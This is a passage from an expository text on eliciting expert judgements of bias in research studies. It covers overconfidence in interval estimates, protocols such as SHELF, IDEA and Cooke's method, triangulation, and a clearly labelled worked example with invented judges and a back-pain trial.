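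Multiplying two uncertain numbers can cause a larger error. Imagine that a confounder is 20 percentage points more common in the treated group and raises the log odds by 0.5, so the bias is roughly 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. One judge takes confounding very seriously and estimates 0.3 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.21. Another is relaxed about it and estimates 0.1 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.03. Their estimates of each number are right on average, but the average of their two products is 0.12, which is 20% too high. Manzi and Forster show that the excess equals the covariance between the two errors, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. If the errors are unrelated, the excess disappears.

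In a small panel, chance matters far more than this. Manzi and Forster simulated four judges estimating how much omitting unemployment would distort a study of education and salaries. The correct value was about −38. The judges' average was −30 with the smallest simulated errors and −39 with slightly larger ones, so the panel with larger errors came closer purely by chance.

### How often ranges contain the truth

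A judge doesn't have to be very accurate if her ranges are wide enough to reflect her likely error. A wide range gives a doubtful study less weight, whereas a narrow range in the wrong place can badly skew the combined result. Most research on ranges has used questions with known answers, so that researchers could count how often the ranges contained the right answer.

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked for 80% ranges and found that people did much better when they answered separate questions about the lower and upper ends. Even so, some people's ranges were only 40% as wide as their knowledge justified. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) had asked for 90% ranges. Andrew Speirs-Bridge, Fiona Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested specialists on questions from their own fields.

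| Intended hit rate | Study and method | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Block and Harper, range only | About 35% |
| 50% | Block and Harper, written best guess first | About 46% |
| 80% | Soll and Klayman, one question for the whole range | About 40% |
| 80% | Soll and Klayman, separate questions for each end | Just under 60% |
| 80% | Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, four-step questions | 68% |
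| 90% | Klayman and colleagues, range only | 43% |

The gap between the intended and actual rates tends to be largest for 90% ranges. In *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain*, Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen (2005) found that people gave ranges of much the same width whatever level of confidence the researchers asked for. Their 50% ranges came closer to the intended rate mainly because that rate was lower.

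This has a large effect on a bias correction. Suppose a judge would mark 0.7 on both sides of the scale whatever the instructions said. An analyst who had asked for a 90% range would calculate a standard deviation of 0.22 on the log scale, compared with 0.36 for a 67% range and 0.53 for a 50% range. The variance of the bias is almost six times as large for the 50% range as for the 90% range. Asking for a 50% range is therefore an easy way to protect against overconfidence.

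### Questions that produce better ranges

Another solution is to let the expert choose her own level of confidence. In the four-step format that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested, the expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, then says how likely the range is to contain the true value. In the usual three-step version, the researcher sets the level of confidence and the expert gives a range to match.

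The analyst then converts everyone's ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose a judge says that a bias is between 0.70 and 1.10, with a best guess of 0.85, and that she is 60% sure of this. To get an 80% range, the analyst can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60 on the log scale, which gives 0.66 to 1.20. If the analyst instead assumes a normal distribution, the multiplier is about 1.52 and the range becomes 0.63 to 1.26. The choice of conversion matters most when a judge reports low confidence.

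Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies, two with epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. The experts predicted rates of infectious disease or numbers of marine invertebrates. After conversion to 80% ranges, their ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (interval 3.5 to 20.3). In the two studies that compared formats, the four-step format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to the three-step format, but the interval was wide (0.04 to 1.18).

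The result is encouraging because the participants were specialists answering questions about their own subjects. They were still overconfident, since their 80% ranges contained the truth only 68% of the time. Assuming a normal distribution, those ranges were too narrow by a factor of about 1.3. Unlike bias judges, these experts also worked in fields where the true numbers eventually become known.

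Matthew Welsh and Steve Begg developed a different method, More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE), in which people never have to name a number. A computer shows a series of pairs of possible values. For each pair, the person picks the value she thinks is closer to the truth and says how sure she is. The computer then builds the final range from the values her choices have not ruled out.

For the Växjö controls, a judge might see 0.5 and 0.9. If she is certain that the truth is closer to 0.9, the computer can discard everything below the midpoint, 0.7. Otherwise, those values stay in. People are often unwilling to exclude a value that they would never have thought of including, and the method takes advantage of this. It also shows them many numbers, so that no single one becomes the anchor.

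In *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)* (2018), Welsh and Begg compared MOLE with eight methods of asking for numbers directly and found that it reduced overconfidence. The main drawback for a bias panel is the time it would take. If each bias needs ten choices, a judge assessing nine biases in each of eight studies would have to make 720 choices. The analyst also has to decide how extreme the first values can be, and a very wide starting range tends by itself to produce wider answers.

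### Correcting ranges that are too narrow

If an analyst knows how often a judge's ranges miss the truth, she can widen them to compensate. Suppose a judge's 67% ranges contain the truth only 45% of the time, which is plausible given the hit rates for 50% and 80% ranges. In a normal distribution, 67% of values lie within 0.974 standard deviations of the mean, and 45% lie within 0.598. The standard deviation should therefore be 0.974/0.598 = 1.63 times what the judge's range implies.

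In the earlier trial with 10 events in each arm, a judge's marks of 0.7 on both sides gave the bias a standard deviation of 0.357 and raised the standard error from 0.45 to 0.57. Multiplying 0.357 by 1.63 gives a standard deviation of 0.58, or a variance of 0.338. Adding the chance variance of 0.2 gives 0.538, so the standard error should be 0.73. The trial then provides as much information as an unbiased one with 3.7 events per arm, instead of 6.1. To express her real uncertainty, the judge should have marked 0.56 on both sides.

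Overconfidence does more harm in large studies. With 100 events per arm, the judge's original range reduces the trial to the equivalent of about 14 events, and the wider range reduces it to fewer than 6. In a synthesis of one large flawed study and several small sound ones, a panel of overconfident judges could give the large study more than twice the weight it should have.

Using several judges helps to some extent. Suppose four judges each have a hit rate of 45%, and the analyst centres a range of their usual width on the average of their estimates. If their errors are independent, this range will contain the truth 77% of the time, which is more than enough. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the judges read the same literature, the hit rate is only about 55%. Adding judges with the same training and blind spots would raise the hit rate very little.

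### Overconfidence before and after seeing data

None of the studies above measured judges' overconfidence separately before and after they saw a study's results. Rhodes and colleagues came closest, but between sessions their judges saw data on past biases, not the trials' results. The judges then gave narrower ranges, but because the true biases are unknown, nobody can tell whether these were too narrow or the earlier ones were needlessly wide.

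*Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (Oskamp, 1965) suggests that more information can raise confidence faster than accuracy. Thirty-two people, including clinical psychologists and psychology students, read about a real patient in four stages and answered the same multiple-choice questions after each one. Between the first and last stages, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Learning a study's result might similarly make a bias judge more confident without making them much more accurate, although an odds ratio is a very different kind of information from a life story.

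Judges would be justified in narrowing their ranges somewhat after seeing a result. In the double-counting example, the standard deviation of the ideal judge's opinion about the bias fell by about 12%. Nobody has measured how much real judges narrow their ranges in that situation.

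## How to record a first judgement and limit its pull

A review team can use a judge's first opinion only if someone recorded it before she saw the results. The team also has to let her correct real mistakes later without erasing the original record. Most of the procedures for this come from fields such as volcanology and infrastructure planning, where analysts have long asked specialists to estimate quantities that nobody could measure.

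### Three protocols that start in private

*Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) compares three established protocols. In all three, experts first answer alone and give their reasons. The protocols differ in what happens to that first answer.

In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), the experts see one another's answers, discuss them and try to agree on a single distribution. If they can't agree, later versions use an average. A bias panel would end up with one range for the older controls at Växjö, and the private first answers would be the only record of what each judge had thought. Without those answers, nobody could tell whether a judge had learned something in the discussion or had given way.

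In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers, and the experts discuss their evidence and clear up misunderstandings about the question, without having to agree. Each expert then gives a second estimate anonymously, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

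Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, has no second round. The analyst uses the first answers but gives some experts more weight than others. To set the weights, she asks test questions whose answers she knows or soon will. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, cite an analysis in which these weights did better than equal weights in 54 of 73 professional studies.

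A bias panel would struggle to write such test questions, because the true bias of a study is almost never known. The closest substitute may be trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors recorded the same outcome. A judge could read the methods of such a trial, estimate how much the two groups' assessments differed, and compare her estimate with the measured difference. But this would test only one kind of bias, and Hanea, Hemming and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another.

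### What a second round adds

Much of the evidence for IDEA's second round comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants, usually in groups of about ten, answered some of 155 questions, such as whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish rebel leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. They made a forecast, discussed it with their group and forecast again. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues found that most participants were more accurate the second time. Those who posted more comments and shared more sources also tended to be more accurate.

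The tournament had no group that forecast twice without a discussion, so a second attempt alone might have helped just as much. The active participants may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

Participants' ranges also narrowed in the second round. In this tournament, more confident people were not reliably more accurate. The most active participants did not become noticeably more confident than the others, so Hanea, Burgman and colleagues suspect that people grew surer because they had seen the rest of the group's ranges. If that happened in a bias panel, the study would get more weight even though nobody had learned anything about it. It would be sensible to ask any judge who narrows her range what she has learned.

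According to Hanea, Hemming and Nane, a few IDEA datasets suggest that experts hold strongly to their initial judgements and change them only when they hear good reasons. This is close to what a bias panel needs, provided the judges can recognise a good reason. There is less evidence for SHELF, but in one study with three experts, the group's answer was better than any of their individual first answers.

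Hanea, Hemming and Nane list many other choices that researchers have not properly tested. Nobody has compared the three protocols in a large experiment. Asking for the range first slightly improved best guesses in online experiments, but it is unclear whether asking for bounds makes people think of ways they could be wrong. Researchers also don't know whether training people to avoid cognitive biases works, whether online panels do as well as face-to-face ones, or how much discussion experts can have before their errors become too alike.

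The limit on the number of questions is another guess. The usual advice is that 20 a day is reasonable, but no study has measured how the quality of judgements declines as the number grows. At 20 a day, a judge assessing nine biases in each of eight studies would need nearly four days for the first round.

### Predicting only the direction

A less demanding option is to ask judges only whether each bias makes the treatment look better or worse, not how large the bias is. This can be enough if the team has studies with opposite biases. Suppose one study gives an odds ratio of 0.7 and probably exaggerates the benefit, while another gives 0.9 and probably understates it. Chance aside, the true value should lie between the two.

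Researchers call this kind of comparison triangulation, after the surveyor's method of locating a distant point from two known ones. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, set five conditions for it. Researchers should:

- compare at least two approaches whose main biases are unrelated;
- make sure that the approaches address the same causal question;
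- allow for differences in how long, and when, people were exposed;
- state the main biases of each approach;
- state the expected direction of each bias where they can, and ideally include approaches whose biases point in opposite directions.

One of their examples is whether breastfeeding makes children thinner. In Britain, breastfed children had a lower body mass index, but better-off mothers were also more likely to breastfeed. In a group of low- and middle-income countries, better-off mothers were equally or less likely to breastfeed. If wealth explained the British finding, the link should disappear or reverse in those countries, and it did disappear. A trial of 17,046 women in Belarus then found that promoting breastfeeding had no effect on children's body mass index. The most likely bias in that trial would have exaggerated the benefit, so it can't easily explain why the trial found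 none.

Lawlor and colleagues also tested an outcome that breastfeeding could not plausibly affect. Parents of breastfed children were less likely to report that pigeons had got into their home, and this link was about as strong as the one between breastfeeding and obesity. Other differences between the families probably explain both links.

However, the expected direction of bias can be wrong. In about a quarter of Moroz and colleagues' childhood cancer comparisons, the bias ran opposite to its usual direction, so a judge who assumed the usual direction would have placed the true value on the wrong side of the result.

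A wrong prediction is also easy to explain away. When Lawlor and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence on blood pressure and heart disease, they expected the drug trials and the long-term observational studies to exaggerate the effect, and a study of genetic variants to have little bias. The genetic study should therefore have shown the smallest effect, but it showed the largest. They attributed this to duration, since genes affect blood pressure throughout life and the drug trials lasted under five years on average. This is plausible, and one of their five conditions covers it, but it would be more convincing if they had written it down before seeing the results.

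Lawlor and colleagues don't require this. They ask researchers to state the directions of bias when they compare results, and they applied their examples mostly to studies that had already been published. They also note that some biases may become apparent only once the analysis begins. In *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024) move the prediction to the planning stage, when researchers work out what each potential bias would do and specify the results they expect. But they expect many teams to use existing data, so some researchers will already know roughly what those data show when they make their predictions.

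Researchers in Bristol have since made triangulation quantitative. They judge how relevant each study is to the target question, estimate the direction and size of its biases, and then pool the corrected results. They applied this to beta-carotene, a nutrient that 13 observational studies had linked to a lower risk of heart disease (relative risk 0.83, 95% interval 0.76 to 0.91). Five randomised trials gave a relative risk of 1.00, and a genetic study gave 1.02. After correction, the results from the three kinds of study agreed, showing little effect, with a combined relative risk of 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02). The framework has researchers judge bias before pooling the results, but not necessarily before reading them. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the people correcting the observational studies had not known which answer would match the trials.

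The order of the corrections may also matter. NIHR Bristol BRC's *Reducing bias in research* describes a continuing project to find out whether the answer changes when software corrects for one type of bias before another. The order makes no difference if all the biases add up on the log scale, but it can if some are proportional. Suppose a study has a log odds ratio of −1.0, an additive bias of −0.2 and a dose that inflated the effect by 25%. Subtracting the additive bias first gives −0.8, and dividing by 1.25 to correct for the dose then gives −0.64. Correcting for the dose first gives −0.8, and subtracting the additive bias then gives −0.60.

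### The GALENOS meetings

GALENOS is an international project that reviews human and animal research on anxiety, depression and psychosis. *The GALENOS approach to triangulating evidence* (Tonia, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) provides guidance for the meetings where the project's panels weigh up both kinds of evidence. The panels include clinicians, researchers who study humans or animals, methodologists and people who have experienced mental illness.

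If the review question is new, broad or disputed, the project team may first hold a meeting to refine the protocol. Tonia and colleagues recommend that any early results shown there should be "completely blinded", so that nobody can tell whether they support a hypothesis. This keeps the results from influencing what the review will cover.

Before the main meeting, by contrast, panel members receive tables of the results, along with the review team's preliminary judgements about the sources and directions of bias. The review team presents this material and answers questions, but leaves the interpretation to the panel. This separation is useful, but both the results and the review team's judgements could still anchor panel members from the start.

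Each member could form their own first judgement if the team initially sent only the descriptions of the studies, asked each member to return the expected directions, and sent the full tables afterwards. This would add little time to meetings that already take a full day or two half days. Tonia and colleagues acknowledge that their process needs a lot of resources, and it is still developing, since GALENOS had held only three of these meetings when they wrote.

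### A staged exercise with invented numbers

A panel that wants to judge the size of a bias as well as its direction could combine parts of these methods. The trial and the judges in this example are invented, but the figures for typical biases come from ROBES.

The trial randomly assigned 400 people with back pain to an exercise programme or to usual care, 200 in each group. Six months later, they reported whether they were in severe pain. The review team is worried about four biases:

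- Patients knew which group they were in.
- The staff enrolling them may have foreseen the next allocation.
- Twenty people dropped out of the exercise group, against ten from the other group.
- Patients in the exercise group saw doctors more often and may have got more painkillers.

A colleague who won't be judging the trial summarises it without the results. The summary includes the drop-out numbers, because these show how the trial went without revealing whether exercise worked.

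The three judges, Anna, Ben and Carol, privately rank the four biases by importance. Anna and Ben put patients knowing which group they were in first, and Carol puts the painkillers first. If a judge's later numbers contradict the ranking, the facilitator can ask which of the two reflects the judge's view.

For each bias, the judges imagine that exercise does nothing and estimate what odds ratio the bias alone could produce. They give a lower and an upper limit first, then a best guess. The range should have a 50% chance of containing the true bias, which helps to limit overconfidence.

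Some judges may find it hard to think in odds ratios. Bojke, Soares and colleagues, in *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, recommend asking about quantities people can observe directly. The facilitator could say that 40 of every 100 patients in usual care report severe pain, and ask how many in the exercise group would report it if exercise had no effect but the flaw were present. An answer of 35 corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.81.

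Each judge writes a sentence explaining each answer and sends the form to someone outside the panel, who keeps a dated copy. The answers are then locked, so judges can add new ones but can't replace the old ones.

The judges now see the typical biases that ROBES found. Unblinded trials with subjective outcomes had an average ratio of 0.83, and about half of such trials should fall between 0.68 and 1.02. After adjustment for other flaws, the average was 0.96 for poor concealment of allocation and 1.01 for incomplete outcome data. The adjusted averages are the right ones to show because the analyst will combine the four biases and should not count their overlap twice. ROBES has no figure for extra painkillers.

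**Second answers.** The judges fill in a new form, again privately. The table shows their best guesses, with their 50% ranges in brackets.

| Bias | Round | Anna | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients knew their group | First | 0.90 (0.80–1.00) | 0.70 (0.60–0.85) | 0.95 (0.85–1.00) |
| | Second | 0.85 (0.70–1.00) | 0.80 (0.65–0.95) | 0.90 (0.75–1.00) |
| Staff foresaw allocation | First | 0.95 (0.85–1.00) | 0.80 (0.70–0.95) | 1.00 (0.90–1.05) |
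| | Second | 0.95 (0.90–1.00) | 0.90 (0.85–1.00) | 0.95 (0.90–1.00) |
| Drop-outs | First | 0.90 (0.80–1.00) | 0.90 (0.80–1.05) | 1.00 (0.90–1.10) |
| | Second | 0.90 (0.80–1.00) | 0.95 (0.85–1.05) | 1.00 (0.90–1.10) |
| Extra painkillers | Both | 0.95 (0.85–1.00) | 0.85 (0.75–0.95) | 0.90 (0.80–0.95) |

Adding biases on the log scale is the same as multiplying the ratios, so Anna's first answers give a total bias of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.73. Ben's give 0.43 and Carol's 0.86, so the median is 0.73. After the second round, the totals are 0.69, 0.58 and 0.77, with a median of 0.69. The analyst can calculate both medians before anyone on the panel sees the trial's result.

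She also needs a standard deviation for each bias. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its centre, so she divides half the width of each range, on the log scale, by 0.674. Anna's first range for patients' knowledge, 0.80 to 1.00, gives 0.112/0.674 = 0.165. Squaring this and adding the squares for the other three biases gives a total variance of 0.084.

In the second round, Anna's total variance rises to 0.118, mainly because she has learned how much unblinded trials vary. If she had seen only the average of 0.83, she might have moved closer to it and become more certain, so the team should always show the spread as well.

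**Results.** The panel now learns that 45 of the 180 people who stayed in the exercise group were in severe pain, compared with 76 of the 190 in usual care. The odds ratio is 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.78. Judges may change their answers again, but only if they give a written reason.

Carol lowers her best guess for drop-outs from 1.00 to 0.90, with a range of 0.80 to 1.00. She writes that if half of the 20 people missing from the exercise group were in severe pain, and those missing from usual care were like the rest of their group, the odds ratio would have been 0.57. The drop-outs alone would then account for a ratio of 0.50/0.57, or 0.88.

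Anna lowers her best guess for patients' knowledge from 0.85 to 0.70, with a range of 0.60 to 0.85, because she thinks an odds ratio of 0.50 is implausibly good for exercise. Ben leaves his estimates unchanged.

A useful test of a reason is whether the judge would have made the same change if the result had pointed the other way. Carol's calculation would still have shown that the missing patients mattered. Anna would not have called exercise too good to be true if it had appeared to make pain worse. Her doubt may be justified, but it comes from the result, so using her new figure would count the result twice.

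### Reporting every stage

At each stage, the analyst uses each judge's answers to correct the trial's estimate, then takes the median corrected estimate and the median standard error, as Turner and colleagues do. For Anna's first answers, the corrected log odds ratio is −0.69 + 0.31 = −0.38, an odds ratio of 0.68. Adding the variance from her uncertainty about the bias to the trial's chance variance of 0.052 gives a total variance of 0.135 and a standard error of 0.37.

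| Answers used | Anna | Ben | Carol | Pooled bias | Pooled odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | – | – | – | – | 0.50 (0.32–0.78) |
| First | 0.68 | 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.68 (0.33–1.41) |
| Second, after typical-bias data | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 (0.32–1.62) |
| After results, with Carol's change only | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 (0.32–1.62) |
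| After results, with both changes | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.86 (0.39–1.91) |

The table shows that Carol's change made no difference to the pooled answer, and that Anna's accounted for the whole move from 0.72 to 0.86. If the team had published only the last row, readers would not have known that the result depended on one judge's disbelief. The individual columns also matter because the median doesn't show that Ben's first answers implied that exercise made pain worse.

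The team should say in its protocol which row will be the main result, since otherwise it could choose the one it liked best. The second answers are a good choice, because the judges had seen data on typical biases but not the trial's result. Reasons like Carol's could go into the main result if the protocol says so, though knowing the result may have prompted her to look harder at the drop-outs. Readers who disagree can use the other rows to see what difference these choices make. Here, every correction leaves an interval that includes 1, so the trial alone can't show that exercise works.

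### What each step is for, and what it costs

The times in this table are rough guesses for one judge assessing four biases in one study.

| Step | Risk it addresses | Support | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a summary without results | The result shapes the estimate | Indirect: reviewers scored identical methods differently when the findings differed | 45 |
| Rank the biases | Judges spend time on trivial flaws or make slips | Reasonable but untested | 5 |
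| Give limits, then a best guess | Anchoring on the best guess | Slightly better best guesses in online experiments; no effect on the width of ranges | 30 |
| Answer alone, give reasons and lock the form | Pressure from colleagues; hindsight | Good evidence of hindsight bias; all three protocols start in private, but locking is untested | 10 |
| See data on typical biases | Judges don't know how large such biases usually are | The data are relevant, but the display may anchor judges | 15 |
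| Answer again | Sticking to a poor first answer | Forecasters improved in a second round, but there was no control group | 20 |
| See the results and give written reasons for changes | Missing flaws that only the data reveal; explaining away an unwelcome result | Reasonable but untested | 20 |

Showing judges data on typical biases is the hardest step to assess. Higgins (2017), in *Recent developments for combining evidence within evidence streams*, reported that a pilot of this step was "proving successful", but the comparison Rhodes and colleagues later published could not separate learning from anchoring. A team that locks in its judges' answers before showing them the data can at least see how far their judgements shift afterwards.

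The whole exercise takes each judge nearly two and a half hours, or just over seven hours for the panel. The last three steps take up 55 minutes of each judge's time, so a team that used only locked first answers would save more than a third of that time. Someone also has to write the summary, and Turner and colleagues allowed at least three hours for each study's checklist.

A team with many studies could run all the steps for only the largest ones, where a judge's range affects the weight most, and ask judges only for the direction of each bias in the rest. Writing down four directions takes a few minutes. In the invented trial, Anna and Ben would have predicted that all four flaws favoured exercise, and Carol would have predicted this for two and been neutral about the other two. The panel would have known before seeing the result that, if the trial reported a benefit, the true odds ratio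 was probably closer to 1 than the reported one, though not by how much.
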